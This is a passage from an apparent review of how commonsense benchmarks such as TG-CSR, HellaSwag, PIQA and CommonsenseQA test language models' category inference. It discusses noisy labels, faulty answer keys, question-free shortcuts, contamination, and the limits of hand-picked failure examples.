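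| Line | Statement | In logic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It was a mountain beaver or a ring | beaver(t) ∨ ring(t) | given |
| 2 | It was not a mammal | ¬mammal(t) | given |
| 3 | Every mountain beaver is a mammal | ∀x (beaver(x) → mammal(x)) | recalled |
| 4 | It was not a mountain beaver | ¬beaver(t) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | It was a ring | ring(t) | lines 1 and 4 |

Only line 3 is a category fact. The model also has to apply it in reverse, from "not a mammal" to "not a mountain beaver", and then eliminate one of two options. A wrong answer could come from any of these steps. A right answer is no more informative, because the question is true-or-false and "not a mammal" suggests a ring more than an animal. A model can also answer correctly while wrongly believing that mountain beavers are true beavers, because it will still class them as mammals.

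CycIC labels this item "logical reasoning". Another item asks which food one couldn't serve to Rosalyn, who is a vegetarian. Answering it requires knowing which options are kinds of meat, but CycIC labels it "norms". Someone who searched the benchmark by label for questions about categories would miss both.

### Sorting benchmarks by a theory of common sense

Santos and colleagues surveyed seven benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and PIQA, and created a shared vocabulary for describing their contents. It records whether a piece of text is a context, a question, a goal or an answer, and it can include the kind of reasoning required. A researcher can then retrieve, say, every question labelled as logical reasoning. The kinds they mention include temporal, spatial and logical reasoning, but not taxonomic reasoning. Of the seven benchmarks, only CycIC came with a label for each question,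 so there were few labelled questions to search.

Two years later, *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense* (Santos, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced TG-CSR, a benchmark based instead on Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs's theory, which divides everyday knowledge into 48 areas. TG-CSR uses nine of them: time, space, scheduling, world states, physical entities, activities, goals, values and quantities, and emotions. Its questions are about four everyday situations, such as a camping trip or a dentist visit, and the model has to judge whether each possible answer fits.

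Category inference isn't one of the nine areas. The nearest is physical entities, which covers objects, their shapes and their parts. Categories are still used to sort the questions, because the type of answer determines which area a question belongs to. If the answers are dates, for example, the question is about time. But the options for a question usually all have the same type, so a model can't use type to find the right one. One exception is a question about where to carry a water bottle on a hike, where a model can reject the option "1000 feet" because it is a distance and not a place.

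The designers also disagreed about whether wine is a sensible thing to bring to a picnic, though they presumably agreed that drinks in general are. Santos and colleagues suggest that common sense may exist at a more general level, so "a drink" might be a better option than "a soda". The problem of exceptions arises here again, because "People bring drinks to picnics" is a generic that some people wouldn't extend to wine.

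On TG-CSR's holiday-abroad scenario, the counterpart to its camping trip, the best early model had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.80 for people. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) knew of no language model that had exceeded 0.8 accuracy on TG-CSR. No scores seem to exist for 2026 models.

A human score of 0.80 also means that people often disagree with the answer key. Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2023), in *TG-CSR*, published the separate judgements of all six people who labelled the benchmark, which is unusual. Kejriwal and colleagues used these judgements to show that the choice of labels could change estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent. They also collected five new labels for each of 2,000 sentences from ComVE, a benchmark that contrasts sentences like "He drinks milk" and "He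 drinks apple". Disagreement among these labels changed ChatGPT's estimated performance by more than 4 percent. A model that failed on a third of CommonsenseQA's category questions would lose about 4.5 points, which would be hard to notice if the labels there are similarly noisy.

### Wrong answers and answers without questions

Some benchmark items have a bad answer key. The vocabulary paper by Santos, Gordon and colleagues includes an example from the benchmark Social IQa in which Skylar comes home after a night and a day of partying. The correct answer to "How would you describe Skylar?" is listed as "a party girl", and "exhausted" counts as wrong, although it is at least as well supported. To be marked correct, a model has to infer a category from a single piece of behaviour.

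In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 public HellaSwag validation items and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. By its judgements, 8.0% of the items had several correct endings and 1.1% had a wrong ending marked as the best. Many more items were too easy, since 85.1% contained wrong endings that make no sense in any context, such as one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car.

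A model can reject an ending like that without reading the question. To see how often this happens, Chizhov and colleagues removed the question and left only the options. These are the results for Gemma 3 12B, in percent:

| Benchmark | Guessing | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 86.4 | 77.1 |
| Global PIQA (English) | 50 | 84.6 | 79.7 |
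| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.9 | 49.8 |

On HellaSwag, an average of 68% of the tested models' answers stayed the same when the question was removed. In one comparison, all ten models got the same 18% of the items right without seeing the text they were supposed to continue. Global PIQA, a corrected and multilingual version of PIQA, has fewer language errors but the same weakness. WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 crowdsourced problems in the style of Winograd's, is the only one of these benchmarks without this weakness. That is less impressive than it looks, because removing the sentence leaves only two short options.

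A model that answers without seeing the question isn't always cheating. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) points out that the model may infer the question from the options. In the paper's example, the options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, so the question is probably about recycling and the answer is the soda can. But a model could also choose the soda can because it is the only drink listed. It would then be using category knowledge to get around the question, which would raise its score for the wrong reason.

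To separate the two cases, Balepur and colleagues asked three strong models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. This criterion reduced the share of suspicious items from 83% to 6% for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The share for HellaSwag was still 31%, so the criticism of that benchmark still applies.

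### Leaked questions and crowded scores

Another problem is contamination: a model can memorise the answers to benchmark items that appear in its training data. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for the exact questions in twelve benchmarks and found 47% of TruthfulQA's items and practically none of HellaSwag's. On MMLU, which consists mostly of exam questions, models scored 85% on the items found online and 75% on the others. Among the commonsense benchmarks, models scored no higher on the items found online in CommonsenseQA (74% against 78%) and PIQA (90% against 91%). They scored higher on those in Social IQa (100% against 80%) and HellaSwag (87% against 78%), although the HellaSwag difference is based on very few items.

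There may be more contamination than this, because the search missed many items that people could find by hand, and developers can download a benchmark as a file. But contamination probably isn't the main reason models can answer HellaSwag items without the question. As Chizhov and colleagues note, models repeated many of their wrong answers without the question, and a model that had memorised the answer key wouldn't do that.

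Balepur and colleagues' audit also has the newest scores. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and some much weaker ones, averaged about 78% on CommonsenseQA, 78% on HellaSwag and 91% on PIQA. The best models scored nearly the same over all twelve benchmarks, with GPT-5 at 87.8%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 87.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 86.5%. When Balepur and colleagues left out the items with two or more writing errors, such as unclear wording or two right answers, Gemini rose from third place to first with 96.1%, and GPT-5 scored 95.8%. So the badly written items were holding the scores down, and these models were already close to the maximum on the others. Nobody appears to have published scores on these benchmarks for the frontier models of late 2026, which would presumably be even closer to the maximum.

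A high benchmark score leaves little room to detect a weakness in category inference. If a model gets 9% of PIQA wrong, some of those mistakes could come from faulty category inference, but they could just as well come from bad questions.

### Hand-picked failures

Critics of language models often use striking examples of failure rather than benchmark scores. Marcus and Davis published a collection of such examples in 2020, which Kocijan and colleagues cite as evidence that language models often give nonsensical answers. Llama 2's contradictory answers about the albatross and Macaw's answer that a sparrow has no feet are similar examples.

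One failure refutes a claim that a model *always* draws some inference. It can also show what kind of mistake to look for, as the sparrow example did for Mitchell and colleagues, who then tested thousands of rules. But it can't show how common the mistake is, because critics don't publish the attempts where the model was right. If a model answers 95% of such questions correctly and its mistakes are independent, someone who tries 50 of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one failure. At 99% accuracy, the chance is still about 39%.

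The usual reply to a published failure is that the next model gets the example right. This has happened so often that published failures are now a poor guide to what models can't do. Critics answer that the example is on the web by then, so the new model may have seen it. The trophy and suitcase example, for instance, has appeared in hundreds of articles about AI. A similar problem arose before large language models. Most entrants to the 2016 Winograd competition had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones.

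Researchers can replace the albatross with a petrel or an invented bird and ask again to test whether the new model succeeds only because it has seen the example. If it passes the variants as well, exposure to the original no longer explains its success. Davis wrote another 60 Winograd schemas in 2015 and, as of 2022, had never published them, so they are well suited to such a check. They can be used only once, though, if the model's developer keeps the questions.

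Kocijan and colleagues proposed that a better test than short puzzles would be to have a system read a long document and answer questions in its own words. Leelawat and Griffin have since run a similar test with the detective game *Watson & Holmes*, whose cases are 1,900 to 4,000 words long. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human players to about the top 5%. The general pessimism of 2022 is therefore out of date, even if the doubts about the Winograd Schema Challenge were justified.

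### Broad benchmarks and dedicated tests

A detective story is far more realistic than "a wug is a robin", but it's even harder to tell from the result whether a model can infer category membership. The tests differ on this roughly as follows:

| Test | Which categories it covers | How it blocks shortcuts | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday ones, in about one question in six | Wrong answers related to the question | Ordinary questions, but with five options |
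| *Watson & Holmes* | Whatever a case happens to involve | Free answers instead of options | Long stories |
| TaxoGlimpse | Ten taxonomies, from shopping to biology | Wrong parents that are close relatives of the right one | Similar to sorting a catalogue |
| COMPS | Everyday things, mostly animals in the later stages | Invented names and distractors | Stilted sentences |
| PrOntoQA | Invented ones, and real ones in some versions | Invented names, distractors and checked proofs | Very low |

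Dedicated tests are clearly better than commonsense benchmarks for finding out whether a model can infer category membership. Misra and colleagues used COMPS to trace GPT-J's failure to the distractor next to the question. A CommonsenseQA score could not have identified such a specific cause. But the dedicated tests can't show whether a model will use a category when nothing in the prompt draws attention to it. Almost every sentence in PrOntoQA is about categories, so the model hardly has to work out that they are relevant.

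Applying the idea behind Winograd's pairs to a longer text could combine the two approaches. For example, one could take a detective story in which the suspect owns a cat, write a second version in which the pet is a lizard, and check whether the model draws a different conclusion about the fur on the victim's sofa.
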